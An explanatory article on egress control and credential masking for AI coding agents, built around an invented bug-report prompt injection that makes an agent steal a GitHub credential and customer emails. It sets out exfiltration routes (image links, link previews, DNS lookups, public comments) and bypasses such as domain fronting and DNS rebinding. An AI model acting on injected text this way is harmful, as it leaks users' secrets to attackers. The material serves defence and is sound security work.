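# Limiting data theft after a prompt injection: egress control and masked credentials in AI agents

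## How a prompt injection becomes a data leak

A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an AI model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The source can be a web page, an email, a shared document or a comment in a code repository. If the model only answers questions, the usual harm is a wrong or strange answer, but an agent with access to files, accounts and the network can be made to send private data to someone who is not entitled to it, which is called exfiltration.

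Two kinds of control limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. Egress control restricts which outbound requests an agent and its programs may make, using rules enforced outside the model. Masking replaces real credentials and personal data with placeholders before the agent can read them. Both are designed on the assumption that a model will sometimes follow hostile text, and neither prevents it from doing so.

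### Agents, tool calls and the shared context

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or contact a server by itself. An agent adds a program, often called a harness, that gives the model a list of tools for tasks such as reading files, running commands or fetching web pages. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the inputs the tool needs. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which is everything the model can read at its next step. The model then runs again on the longer context, and the loop continues until it writes a final answer.

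In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) built roughly the simplest agent that can leak data. With a made-up secret already in its context, it reads one web page and then writes a single action, which either ends the task or posts content to an address. The tools are dummies that only record the model's request, so nothing leaves the machine. As in a commercial product, the model writes the request and a separate program, the harness, carries it out, so a check between the two can refuse it. The harness also supplies the context, so it can replace a real value with a placeholder before the model reads it.

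Prompt injection works because a language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page in one stream. *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison: "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens." A well-built database query sends the command and the data, such as a customer's name, through separate channels, so the database never executes the name, even if it contains a command. Language models have no second channel. Developers mark where each piece of text came from and train models to give some sources priority, but this priority is a learned tendency that can fail.

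Rahman and Kim tested an agent whose policy forbade sending a secret anywhere except one trusted host. When a page presented the leak as a routine part of the task, such as a checksum that the request had to include, gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials. Without the policy, it did so in 38.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. More openly worded attacks always failed, with or without the policy. So the model leaked the secret because it mistook the injected text for part of its task description, not because the text defeated the policy.

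The word "token" is confusing here because it has three meanings. Willison uses it for the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model splits its input into. Security engineers use it for a string that grants access to a service. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends "short-lived tokens" for agents in this sense, for which "credential" is a clearer name. Some products that mask personal data use "token" for the stand-in value, and "placeholder" is clearer for that.

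### Three conditions for theft

An agent that follows hostile text does not necessarily leak data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no data to take, no way to reach the model, or no way to get the data out.

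The combination is easy to assemble by accident because each tool looks reasonable on its own. An email inbox meets two of the conditions because it is full of private data and anyone can send a message to it. A tool that fetches web pages meets the third, since its requests can carry data out.

Egress control limits where an agent can send data. It rarely blocks sending altogether, because most useful agents need some network access. Masking limits access to private data, but only for the values it replaces. A thief can't use a masked credential but can still read the source code next to it. Neither control reduces the agent's exposure to untrusted text. Keeping outside text away from the agent would remove that exposure, but an agent that handles bug reports has to read them.

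### One bug report, step by step

Suppose a developer at a small online shop uses a coding agent. The shop keeps its code in a public repository on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The agent has a GitHub credential so that it can read bug reports and propose changes, and it can also open a file of customer email addresses on the developer's machine. A theft could then happen as follows.

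1. An attacker files a bug report about a plausible fault in the checkout page. Part of the report is invisible to a person who views it in a browser but present in the text that a program receives.
2. The developer asks the agent to fix the newest bug.
3. The model writes a tool call for the report. The harness fetches it and puts the whole text, hidden part included, into the context.
4. The hidden part describes an extra chore as if it belonged to the diagnosis: gather the credential and the customer file, and submit them to an outside address. The model treats the chore as part of the job.
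5. The model writes tool calls that read the credential and the file. The real values are now in its context.
6. The model writes a command that makes a web request to the attacker's address, with those values inside the request. The harness runs the command.
7. The attacker's server records the request. This is the callback, a request from the agent's side to a server the attacker controls. The theft is complete at this point, whatever the server answers.
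8. The agent fixes the checkout page and reports success.

With masking, the model would find placeholders instead of the credential and the addresses at step 5, and the attacker would receive useless strings. Egress control refuses the request at step 6.

The example is invented, but Willison describes a similar attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated against a real product, Google's AI coding program Antigravity. The hostile text was set in one-pixel type on a web page presented as an integration guide. It led Google's Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser. Hostile text can also enter through sources other than web pages and bug reports. NVIDIA's security team lists code repositories, proposed code changes, a project's version history and the instruction files that coding agents load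 at startup.

None of the eight steps breaks a rule that GitHub or the operating system could check. NVIDIA points out that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as their user. The developer may read the customer file, so the agent may too. In computer security, the agent is called a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Ordinary access control checks which account a request comes from, but not who instigated it.

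Masking a GitHub credential means the agent sees only a placeholder, but the agent can still act through GitHub because a program outside the model replaces the placeholder with the real credential when a permitted request needs it. An attacker who cannot steal the credential may still get the agent to publish private code with it.

### The ways out

The web request in step 6 is only one route. An agent's data can leave by at least six:

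- The agent fetches a web address that has the stolen data written into it, and the server at the other end logs the address.
- The model puts an image link in its answer, and the chat window contacts the attacker's server by itself in order to display the picture.
- The agent posts a link in a messaging app, and the app visits the address to build a preview before anyone clicks.
- A shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) starts a separate program that opens its own connection.
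- A DNS lookup, the query that turns a site's name into a numeric address, carries data spelled out in the name to a name server that the attacker runs, even if no connection to the site ever follows.
- The agent writes the data to a service it is supposed to use, for instance as a public comment on GitHub, where the attacker reads it.

The last route needs no callback to an attacker's server. Most egress control relies on an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. An allowlist that includes GitHub won't block this route.

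### Why designers assume that some injections succeed

Developers also try to stop the injection itself, by filtering hostile text and by training the model to ignore it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why the company does not rely on these defenses. Newer models mostly ignore the blunt commands used in early attacks, but the attacks that still work resemble social engineering, which deceives people with plausible requests. In a 2025 example, outside researchers wrote an email that read like an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring and mentioned in passing that the assistant had full authorization to process employee records. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests. To catch such a message, a filter has to recognize that it is deceptive, often without the context needed to tell.

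OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the employer sets a refund limit in software that the worker can't override. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that a separate check on outgoing data exists for the rest, but it doesn't say how many attacks fall into each group.

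Rahman and Kim's results are more favorable to filters. A detector used only to judge whether a page contained an injection flagged every one of their reworded attacks and raised no false alarms. But they had written those pages to get past the agent, and an attacker who knows about the detector will try to get past both.

Their other results show how little effort rewriting can take. Five paraphrases of a single attack on gpt-4o had success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would succeed about 96% of the time. But when Rahman and Kim wrote 13 attacks around new pretexts, all 130 trials failed. A page that already works therefore seems more valuable than a new pretext, because others can copy and vary it.

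Human approval is a weak substitute. NVIDIA warns that developers who must confirm every action get used to confirming and stop reading.

Newer models do much better than gpt-4o. Most of the figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a model. VentureBeat reported the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Claude Fable 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) covers its successor.

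| Model and date | Test | Attacks that succeed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
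| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Attacks hidden in material from tools, average over attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Attacks hidden in material from tools | 2.87% | Cross |

These tests differ too much to rank the models. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in its coding test, while 2.09% succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in the test that produced Fable 5's 0.41%. Stronger attacks are a likelier explanation than a weaker model, though the rates alone are not enough to confirm this. All the models in the table have successors. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2, which has a section on prompt injection, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models date from November 2026, and their rates may be higher or lower than those in the table.

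For OpenAI's models, the table shows the failure rate for attacks in material from tools, because the attacker in the bug report example is not the user. The failure rate is lower for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of those.

The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. At 2.87%, about one attack in 35 succeeds, so an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts if they were independent. Real attempts are not. With a 17.8% chance each, eight independent attempts would have produced the cumulative success rate against Opus 4.6 that attackers actually reached by the 200th. Some tasks evidently resist repeated attack, while others fail early. TechRepublic rightly cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in ordinary use, where most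 bug reports contain no attack. But filing a bug report takes almost no effort, and a stolen credential works until someone revokes it.

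## How egress control is built

One early egress control on a chat product applied to images. In 2023, ChatGPT displayed an image from any web address that the model wrote into its answer, so injected text could send private data out through image links. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts how its researcher reported the problem early that year and found little interest at OpenAI in fixing it.

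In December 2023, OpenAI changed the ChatGPT web page to check with an OpenAI server whether an image's address was safe before displaying the image. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked". The iPhone app didn't have the check yet, and Willison expected that a clever attacker could get data past it by putting the data in subdomains or file names.

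Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat in May 2023 with a Content-Security-Policy header, which a website sends with a page to tell the browser where it may load images, scripts and other material from. The browser enforces the list, so nothing the model writes can change it, but images from anywhere else don't load. OpenAI's check allows ordinary images but has to judge each address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that this is difficult because an address can carry data as well as name a destination. The company's later check looks at the exact address rather than only the site.

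Link previews in messaging apps leak data in a similar way, and PromptArmor warns that the agent OpenClaw is exposed by default on Telegram. The preview request comes from the messaging app or its servers, so a firewall around the agent never handles it. The program that posts the message has to prevent the preview. For Slack, Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, recommends switching off two settings, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on a repository automatically, replace any address on an unlisted domain with "(redacted)" in the agent's output, according to GitHub's *Network Permissions*.

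ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode that closes several of these routes together. Browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. A stored page can still contain an injection that misleads the model. ChatGPT may also stop showing images in ordinary answers, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reported that users lose agent mode and deep research, and quoted OpenAI's warning that data may still escape through connected apps or undiscovered techniques.

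### One request through Claude Code's sandbox

A coding agent needs a broader control because a shell command can start any program, and that program can open its own network connections. A harness can inspect a command before running it, but NVIDIA points out that the harness has no control over the programs the command then starts. The operating system can control those programs, so developers run the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network.

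Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox for shell commands and every process they start. Anthropic documents the path of an outbound request through it:

1. The command has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a separate network namespace, a private view of the network with no connection to the outside. On macOS the operating system blocks every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy.
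2. The proxy is a program outside the sandbox, on the same machine, through which outbound requests pass and which can refuse or alter them. Claude Code sets environment variables that tell programs where to find it.
3. The command names the host it wants, and the proxy compares the name with lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty. The proxy always refuses a denied domain.
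4. If the host is on neither list, the usual result is a prompt. The developer can refuse, allow the host for the session, or allow it permanently. With the strict allowlist setting, the proxy refuses without asking.
5. If the host is allowed, the proxy looks up its numeric address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses.
6. The proxy opens the connection and passes the data along.

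The lookup in step 5 guards against a harmless-looking name that resolves to an internal address. Programs on a developer's machine, such as a test database, often accept local connections without a password. The address 169.254.169.254 is more dangerous because a machine rented from a cloud provider can query it for information about itself, which often includes temporary credentials. An attacker who controls an allowed name could point it at the developer's machine or at this address. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to any address an allowed name resolved to.

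The check leaves some gaps on purpose. It lets an allowed name lead to a private company address so that intranet sites work. It also doesn't apply when the command asks for a numeric address directly, and access then depends on the allowed list. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional proxy that also blocks names leading to private company addresses. But OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that a hostile name server can use DNS rebinding, giving a public address when the proxy checks and a private one when the connection opens. To prevent this, the proxy would have to connect to the same numeric address it checked.

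In Claude Code's sandbox, a program that ignores the environment variables in step 2 can't connect to the network or send its own DNS queries. The proxy looks up a name only after confirming that the list allows it, so in strict mode data encoded in an unlisted name never reaches an attacker's name server.

Setting the proxy variables alone doesn't provide that protection, which comes from removing the direct route. Anthropic notes that the standard web-request function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores the variables by default. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes a different approach, in which rules in the network layer redirect all web traffic to the proxy, so programs don't need to be configured to use it.

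### What a hostname check cannot see

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind addresses that start with "https". To make such a connection through a proxy, a program asks for a tunnel to a named host, then encrypts everything it sends through the tunnel. The proxy can identify the host and count the bytes, but it can't read which page the program requested, whether it was downloading or uploading, or what data it sent. If the list of allowed hosts includes github.com, the program can reach every repository and comment form on github.com.

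The proxy can't reliably verify the host either. Many unrelated websites share the servers of a large content delivery network, a company that stores and serves pages on their behalf. In a technique called domain fronting, a program asks the proxy for an allowed site on such a network, then requests a different site on the same servers inside the encrypted tunnel. The proxy checks only the first name because it can't read the encrypted one, so if the network accepts the mismatch, the request reaches a site that isn't on the list. Anthropic lists domain fronting as a limitation of Claude Code's default proxy, and Docker, whose sandboxes for agents use a similar filter, calls the problem inherent to HTTPS proxying.

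TLS termination removes this blind spot. The proxy decrypts the connection, reads the request and changes it if necessary, then encrypts it again for the real server. It has to pose as the real server, which programs normally treat as an attack, so the administrator installs a certificate inside the sandbox that tells programs to trust the proxy. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, does this automatically, with a new certificate authority for each sandbox. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* says the proxy also requires the site named inside the request to match the destination, which should stop ordinary domain fronting.

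Some connections fail when the proxy terminates TLS. For example, a server may require a certificate from the client, which the proxy can't supply. OpenShell therefore lets an operator exempt a destination, so that the proxy relays its traffic without decrypting it. A terminating proxy also handles every password and document in readable form, which makes it a target for attackers.

TLS termination alone doesn't filter traffic. Claude Code has an experimental setting for it, meant for replacing placeholders with real credentials, and Anthropic states that this setting adds no content inspection. An organization that wants inspection has to run its own proxy. Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and local-address check don't apply to traffic sent to that proxy, so the proxy has to replace all three.

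### Rules finer than a domain

The same hostname rule can mean different things in different products. In the firewall of GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, an entry for github.com also covers every subdomain, while in Codex it covers only that exact name. The pattern `*.example.com` includes example.com itself in GitHub's Agentic Workflows but excludes it in Codex. A team that copies a list from one product to another can allow or block sites without noticing.

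The simplest refinement is to restrict the port, a number that directs a connection to a particular service on a machine. In Claude Code, an entry without a port allows all of them. OpenShell always checks both the port and the program making the connection. It records a fingerprint of each permitted program when that program first runs, and refuses the connection if the file later changes. In one of NVIDIA's examples, only the download program curl may contact GitHub's API, and only to read. Program rules stop unexpected software from connecting, but they do little against an injected agent that uses a permitted program, because the agent chooses what the program requests.

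Once the proxy can read requests, it can also apply rules to the HTTP method and the path. The method is the verb at the start of a web request, such as GET, which fetches a page, or POST, which submits data. The path is the part of the address after the host name. Copilot's firewall accepts path rules, so an administrator can allow only one project's folder on a package server. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for Codex in the cloud that limits requests to GET and two other methods normally used for reading.

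A read-only rule doesn't stop data theft through a server the attacker controls, because a GET request can carry stolen data in its address and the attacker can read the server's logs. The rule does help on GitHub, where the attacker can't read the logs and needs the agent to publish something, which the rule prevents. But it also blocks legitimate work, because it forbids POST requests, which Git uses even to download code over HTTPS.

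In GraphQL, a query language that GitHub and others offer, reads and writes use the same path and method, so a proxy has to read the request body to tell them apart. OpenShell can parse these bodies. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a git proxy in the web version of Claude Code, which checks that the agent is pushing code only to the branch set for the session before adding the real GitHub credential.

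By default, OpenShell's method and path rules start in audit mode, in which the proxy logs a forbidden request but still forwards it. NVIDIA recommends this mode for testing, but the rules can't stop data theft until the operator switches to enforcement.

A proxy that can read requests can search them for secrets. Many credentials have a recognizable form, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of characters, and email addresses are easy to match. The proxy can block a request that contains a match or hold it for approval. However, an agent that can run commands can compress or encode a file before sending it, so the pattern no longer matches. Blocking every string that looks random would stop many ordinary uploads too.

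OpenAI has built another kind of content check, called Safe Url, into ChatGPT. It tries to detect whether an outgoing address contains information the assistant learned in the conversation, rather than looking for the format of a secret. If it does, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The same mechanism covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research. It can catch private facts that have no fixed format, such as a diagnosis, but the user still has to judge some cases.

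### Which systems start offline

Most of these products let someone add allowed destinations, so the default access matters less than who can change it. OpenAI also rents out hosted containers, isolated environments on its own servers where a model can run commands. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes a proxy beside these containers that sends all outbound requests through one central set of rules. OpenAI's *Shell* gives the containers' default settings. Unlike the other products here, E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, starts with internet access open.

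| System | Network access at the start | Who can widen it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hosted containers | None | An administrator sets the organization's list; each request then chooses domains from it | OpenAI |
| Codex in the cloud | None while the agent works, full access during setup | Whoever configures the environment | OpenAI |
| Codex on a developer's machine | None for commands | The developer, within any limits an administrator sets | OpenAI |
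| Copilot cloud agent | A recommended allowlist | Repository administrators, unless the organization's owners prevent it | GitHub |
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | Unrestricted until the user turns the sandbox on, then no domains | The developer or a settings file in the repository, unless an administrator locks the list | Anthropic |
| OpenShell | None | An operator, by editing the policy or approving a blocked request | NVIDIA |
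| E2B | Unrestricted | Already open; the developer can restrict it | E2B |

In the cloud, the Codex agent can start offline because setup scripts download the software a project needs beforehand. The connection closes and OpenAI removes any secrets configured for the environment before the agent starts. On a developer's own machine, network access and the filtering proxy have separate settings, so a developer who turns on only network access gives commands unrestricted access.

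The Copilot agent starts with internet access because it has to download software while it works. Its recommended allowlist covers package registries, container registries and the servers that verify certificates. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed change showing the address and the command that made the request, so a reviewer can learn of an attempted theft. Since April 2026, organizations have been able to set the firewall for all their repositories, but according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), the default still leaves the choice to each repository's settings.

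Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from editing the tool's settings files. But a downloaded project can include its own settings file, which an attacker may have written. Unless an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory, that file can loosen it, for example by naming commands that should run outside it. By default, Claude Code also runs commands with no sandbox if a required component is missing, but administrators can make it exit instead.

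### What runs outside the sandbox

The sandbox in Claude Code surrounds shell commands, and an agent has other ways to act:

- The built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules. The sandbox's allowed list doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. In the other direction, a rule that lets this tool fetch from a domain also opens the domain to sandboxed commands.
- Local tool servers, which give the agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), run with the user's full access.
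- So do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as before a tool call.
- A command that fails in the sandbox can run again outside it. The model asks for this, and usually the developer has to approve. But if the developer has already set a rule that allows the command, the rule approves the second run too, without a prompt.

A strict sandbox setting turns off the second run. For the other gaps, Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program, with a short list of allowed hosts. That list must also include the host the agent uses to reach the model.

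Other products' network controls have similar limits. Copilot's firewall covers programs that the agent starts through its command tool, but not MCP servers or setup steps. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that Codex's network rules don't govern app connectors, MCP servers or browser use, which have their own controls. NVIDIA's security team instead recommends one sandbox around everything.

### What an allowlist costs to run

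The most immediate drawback is that some tools stop working. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers and plain SSH, which is used to log in to remote machines, can't connect even to an allowed host because they don't use the proxy. Docker, which runs containers, doesn't work at all. On macOS, GitHub's command-line program, gh, may reject the certificates of the sites it contacts.

For many of these failures, Anthropic's documentation suggests adding the command to a list of exceptions. Commands on that list run outside the sandbox with full access to files and the network. Some exceptions allow more than they appear to. For example, an exception for Docker's compose command covers anything specified in the project's compose file, which the agent can edit.

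Approval prompts take up users' attention, and Anthropic built its sandbox partly to reduce this. Anthropic says sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use, though that figure doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped. Each new domain can trigger another prompt, so products remember earlier answers to reduce the number. NVIDIA's security team advises against this because an attacker can later exploit access that the developer allowed for a legitimate reason. However, NVIDIA's own OpenShell keeps an approved destination open until the operator destroys the sandbox.

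Claude Code and Codex can also have a second model make the decision. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent lists the hosts that a command needs, and a classifier reviews both the command and the list. The approval ends when the command does, which avoids the problem of remembered answers. Codex has an optional reviewer that looks for signs of data theft and blocks the action if the review itself fails. Both reduce the developer's work, but a model now makes a decision that a fixed rule or a person would otherwise make.

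Finally, there is pressure to allow too much access. OpenAI says finding the right domains can take trial and error, and each error interrupts someone's work. Codex in the cloud therefore offers a ready-made list of about 70 domains for common software needs. The list includes github.com, gitlab.com and google.com, where strangers can post material. Docker's Balanced policy also includes code hosts, although Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing github.com permits access to anything its users upload. NVIDIA recommends the safer method of allowing almost nothing at first and adding destinations from the log of refused requests, though this takes longer and requires someone to read the log.

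### A short allowlist for the shop

The online shop's agent reads bug reports, downloads JavaScript packages and proposes changes on GitHub. Suppose the developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox with the strict allowlist, prevents the agent from rerunning commands outside the sandbox, and allows only github.com, api.github.com and registry.npmjs.org, which serves the packages.

The hidden text in the bug report still misleads the model, and the model still reads the GitHub credential and the customer file, because sandboxed commands can read most of the computer by default. The theft fails when the command tries to connect to the attacker's address, because the proxy refuses connections to addresses that aren't on the list. With the ordinary setting, the developer would have seen a prompt for an unfamiliar domain in the middle of a routine repair and might have approved it.

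The injected text could direct the model to the web-fetching tool instead, so the developer has to restrict that tool as well. The agent only needs to download from the package server, so a proxy that terminates TLS could allow only GET requests to that server.

GitHub is harder to restrict because this agent's job is to send text there. Anthropic advises that an agent with broad credentials for an allowed domain should not be able to use that domain to send data out. A read-only rule would stop the agent from publishing the customer file in a comment, but it would also stop it from delivering the repair. A path rule could allow pull requests (proposed changes) in the shop's repository and block comments and all other repositories. But the repository is public, so anyone can read a pull request as soon as it appears. A pull request with customer addresses in its description would have the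 same host, method and path as a legitimate repair, so the rule would allow it.

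## How credential masking is built

Masking keeps the real credential out of the sandbox, whereas an allowlist stops a theft only after the model has read the credential.

Claude Code also has a deny mode, which withholds credentials. Sandboxed commands can't read a listed credential file, and Claude Code removes a listed variable before each command starts. This suits secrets the agent never needs, but the shop's agent needs its GitHub credential to open pull requests. For credentials like this, mask mode lets a command use the credential without being able to read it.

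### From placeholder to real credential

Developers often keep credentials in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Suppose the shop's developer keeps the GitHub credential in a variable called `GH_TOKEN`. Anthropic documents how mask mode would handle it:

1. The developer lists `GH_TOKEN` in a personal settings file, sets its mode to "mask", and names api.github.com as the only host that may receive the real value.
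2. Claude Code creates a placeholder, which Anthropic calls a sentinel, for that session only.
3. Every sandboxed command starts with the placeholder in `GH_TOKEN`. A command that prints the variable prints the placeholder, so the model's context and the logs never contain the real value.
4. A command writes the placeholder into its request to GitHub, in the header where the credential belongs, and the request goes to the proxy.
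5. The proxy checks the destination against the allowed domains and decrypts the request. If the destination is also on the credential's own host list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value.
6. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it on.

Of the two lists in step 5, the allowed domains determine where a command can connect, and the credential's host list determines which hosts can receive the real value. If the developer leaves out the host list, the proxy inserts the real value on requests to every host in the allowed-domains setting. In the shop, a command could then send the real GitHub credential to the package server.

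Masking needs TLS termination because, in step 5, the placeholder travels inside the encrypted part of the request. If the developer forgets to turn on Claude Code's experimental setting for this, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects it, so the login fails but nothing leaks. By default, the proxy does not replace placeholders in unencrypted HTTP requests. Anthropic warns that doing so would send the credential across the network in readable form, to a server whose identity nobody had verified.

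### The bug report again, with a masked credential

The agent now makes two kinds of request. One opens a pull request through GitHub's API, as the developer wanted. The other, prompted by the hidden text in the bug report, tries to send `GH_TOKEN` and the customer file to the attacker's address.

| Destination | What the proxy does | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| api.github.com | Forwards the request with the real credential | The pull request and a valid credential |
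| Attacker's address, not on the allowlist | Refuses the connection | Nothing |
| Attacker's address, which the developer approved by mistake | Forwards the request unchanged | The placeholder and the real customer addresses |

GitHub can't detect that the agent never held the credential. The attacker can't log in to GitHub with the placeholder, because GitHub never issued it. But the third row still shows a data breach, because the customer addresses leave in the same request.

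Products differ in how they handle a placeholder sent to the wrong host. Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers, forwards the request with the placeholder still in it, according to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*. The proxy described in 21st.dev's *Security & limits* drops any request that still contains a recognizable placeholder after substitution. In the third row, that would also have stopped the theft of the customer addresses. But it isn't a reliable defense against data theft, because an attacker who leaves the placeholder out, or has the agent encode it first, still gets the file.

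### Why a project can't switch masking on

Whoever writes a mask entry decides which hosts may receive the real credential. If Claude Code accepted mask entries from a project's settings file, an attacker could publish a project that masks `GH_TOKEN` and lists the attacker's server as a permitted host, and the proxy would send the real token there.

Claude Code therefore accepts mask entries and the TLS setting only from the developer's personal settings, an administrator's settings or a command-line option. A project can still add deny entries, because they only remove access.

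Project settings files have created security vulnerabilities before. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities in Claude Code, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, that attackers could exploit before the developer agreed to trust a project's folder. In the most direct case, a settings file inside the project could run the attacker's command at startup.

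### Other products with the same design

OpenAI uses placeholders in the sandboxes it hosts for agents. A developer stores the GitHub credential in a vault, and the variable in the sandbox contains only a placeholder. OpenAI accepts only exact host names, with no wildcards, and its proxy supplies secrets only over HTTPS on two ports. Anthropic's Managed Agents is more permissive, accepting wildcards and offering an "unrestricted" option. Anthropic warns that with this option, the environment's network policy is the only limit on where the secret can go.

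Docker's sandboxes also receive only a placeholder. The real value can stay in a password manager such as 1Password, and Docker says the lookup happens on the host machine, outside the sandbox.

Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* documents an open-source version for Hermes, the company's agent. The proxy mainly protects the keys that Hermes uses to call AI models. By default, Hermes refuses to start the sandbox if the proxy isn't running. If an operator changes that setting, Hermes puts the real keys in the sandbox when the proxy is down. Nous Research also points out that the protection depends on the private key that signs the proxy's certificates, because someone who steals that key can pose as the proxy.

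### Requests that carry a signature

Substitution works when a program sends its secret unchanged. Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, uses a signature scheme called SigV4, in which the program doesn't send its secret key but uses it to compute a signature over the contents of the request. AWS then checks the signature against its own record of the key. A program that holds a placeholder computes the wrong signature, and the proxy can't fix it by replacing text because the request contains neither the key nor the placeholder.

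Claude Code's proxy signs the request again. An AWS credential has two main parts, a secret key and an access key ID, and only the ID appears in the request. If the developer masks both, the proxy detects the ID's placeholder, looks up the real pair and computes a new signature. If the developer masks only the secret key, the request carries the real ID and an invalid signature, so the proxy has no placeholder to detect and AWS rejects the request.

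The proxy can't recompute the signatures on streaming uploads, presigned URLs (web addresses with a signature built in) or requests that use SigV4A, a newer variant of the signing scheme. It blocks these requests by default. A setting makes it forward them instead, but AWS still refuses them, so the only benefit is that the program sees AWS's own error message.

The other products don't sign requests again. In Managed Agents, a program that computes an AWS signature from the placeholder fails. OpenAI recommends keeping such a credential in the developer's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the signed operation. Hermes has a riskier gap, because its sandbox holds the real AWS or Google Cloud credentials if they are present in environment variables. Nous Research says that most developer laptops have these variables for unrelated programs. Hermes warns about them but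 starts anyway, so a developer who sets up the proxy to protect a model key can leave a cloud account exposed.

### Values with structure, and patterns that miss

A credential can also be part of a longer value that programs need to read. For example, a database connection string contains a user name, a password, a host and a database name. If Claude Code replaced the whole string with a placeholder, programs could not read the host from it. The developer can instead provide a pattern that matches the password, and Claude Code masks only that part.

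Claude Code can also mask values inside a JSON Web Token, a signed credential made up of readable fields called claims. One of Anthropic's examples masks the claim that contains an API key and leaves the rest readable.

Partial masking lets a program parse the value, but the value may still not work. For example, a masked password in a connection string doesn't work with most database drivers, because they don't use the proxy. Some programs also check a credential's format at startup, and Anthropic warns that they may reject a placeholder.

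Credentials stored in files also need protection. GitHub's command-line program, gh, can keep its credential in a configuration file along with other settings. On Linux, Claude Code shows sandboxed commands a copy of the file with a placeholder in place of the credential, so gh can still read the other settings. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file entirely, so a tool that uses the file to log in doesn't work inside the sandbox.

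A pattern that matches nothing can leave the credential exposed. This might happen because the developer mistyped the pattern or a new version of the program renamed the field. By default, Claude Code then skips the entry, and commands on Linux can read the real file. Anthropic chose this default for credentials that may legitimately be absent, and recommends switching to deny if the pattern might miss a secret that is there.

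Claude Code handles other problems safely by default. It blocks a file that is larger than 8 MiB or isn't plain text, and it blocks a whole directory if the developer lists one. But if it searches a file and finds nothing to mask, it leaves the file exposed. This is worse than blocking the file, partly because everything appears to work. Anthropic suggests a simple check: have the agent print the file in a sandboxed command and see whether a placeholder appears.

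### Brokers that make the connection themselves

A placeholder proxy has to find the placeholder in whatever request the agent writes. A credential broker, a trusted service that holds credentials and adds them on the agent's behalf, can avoid this search by making the connection itself.

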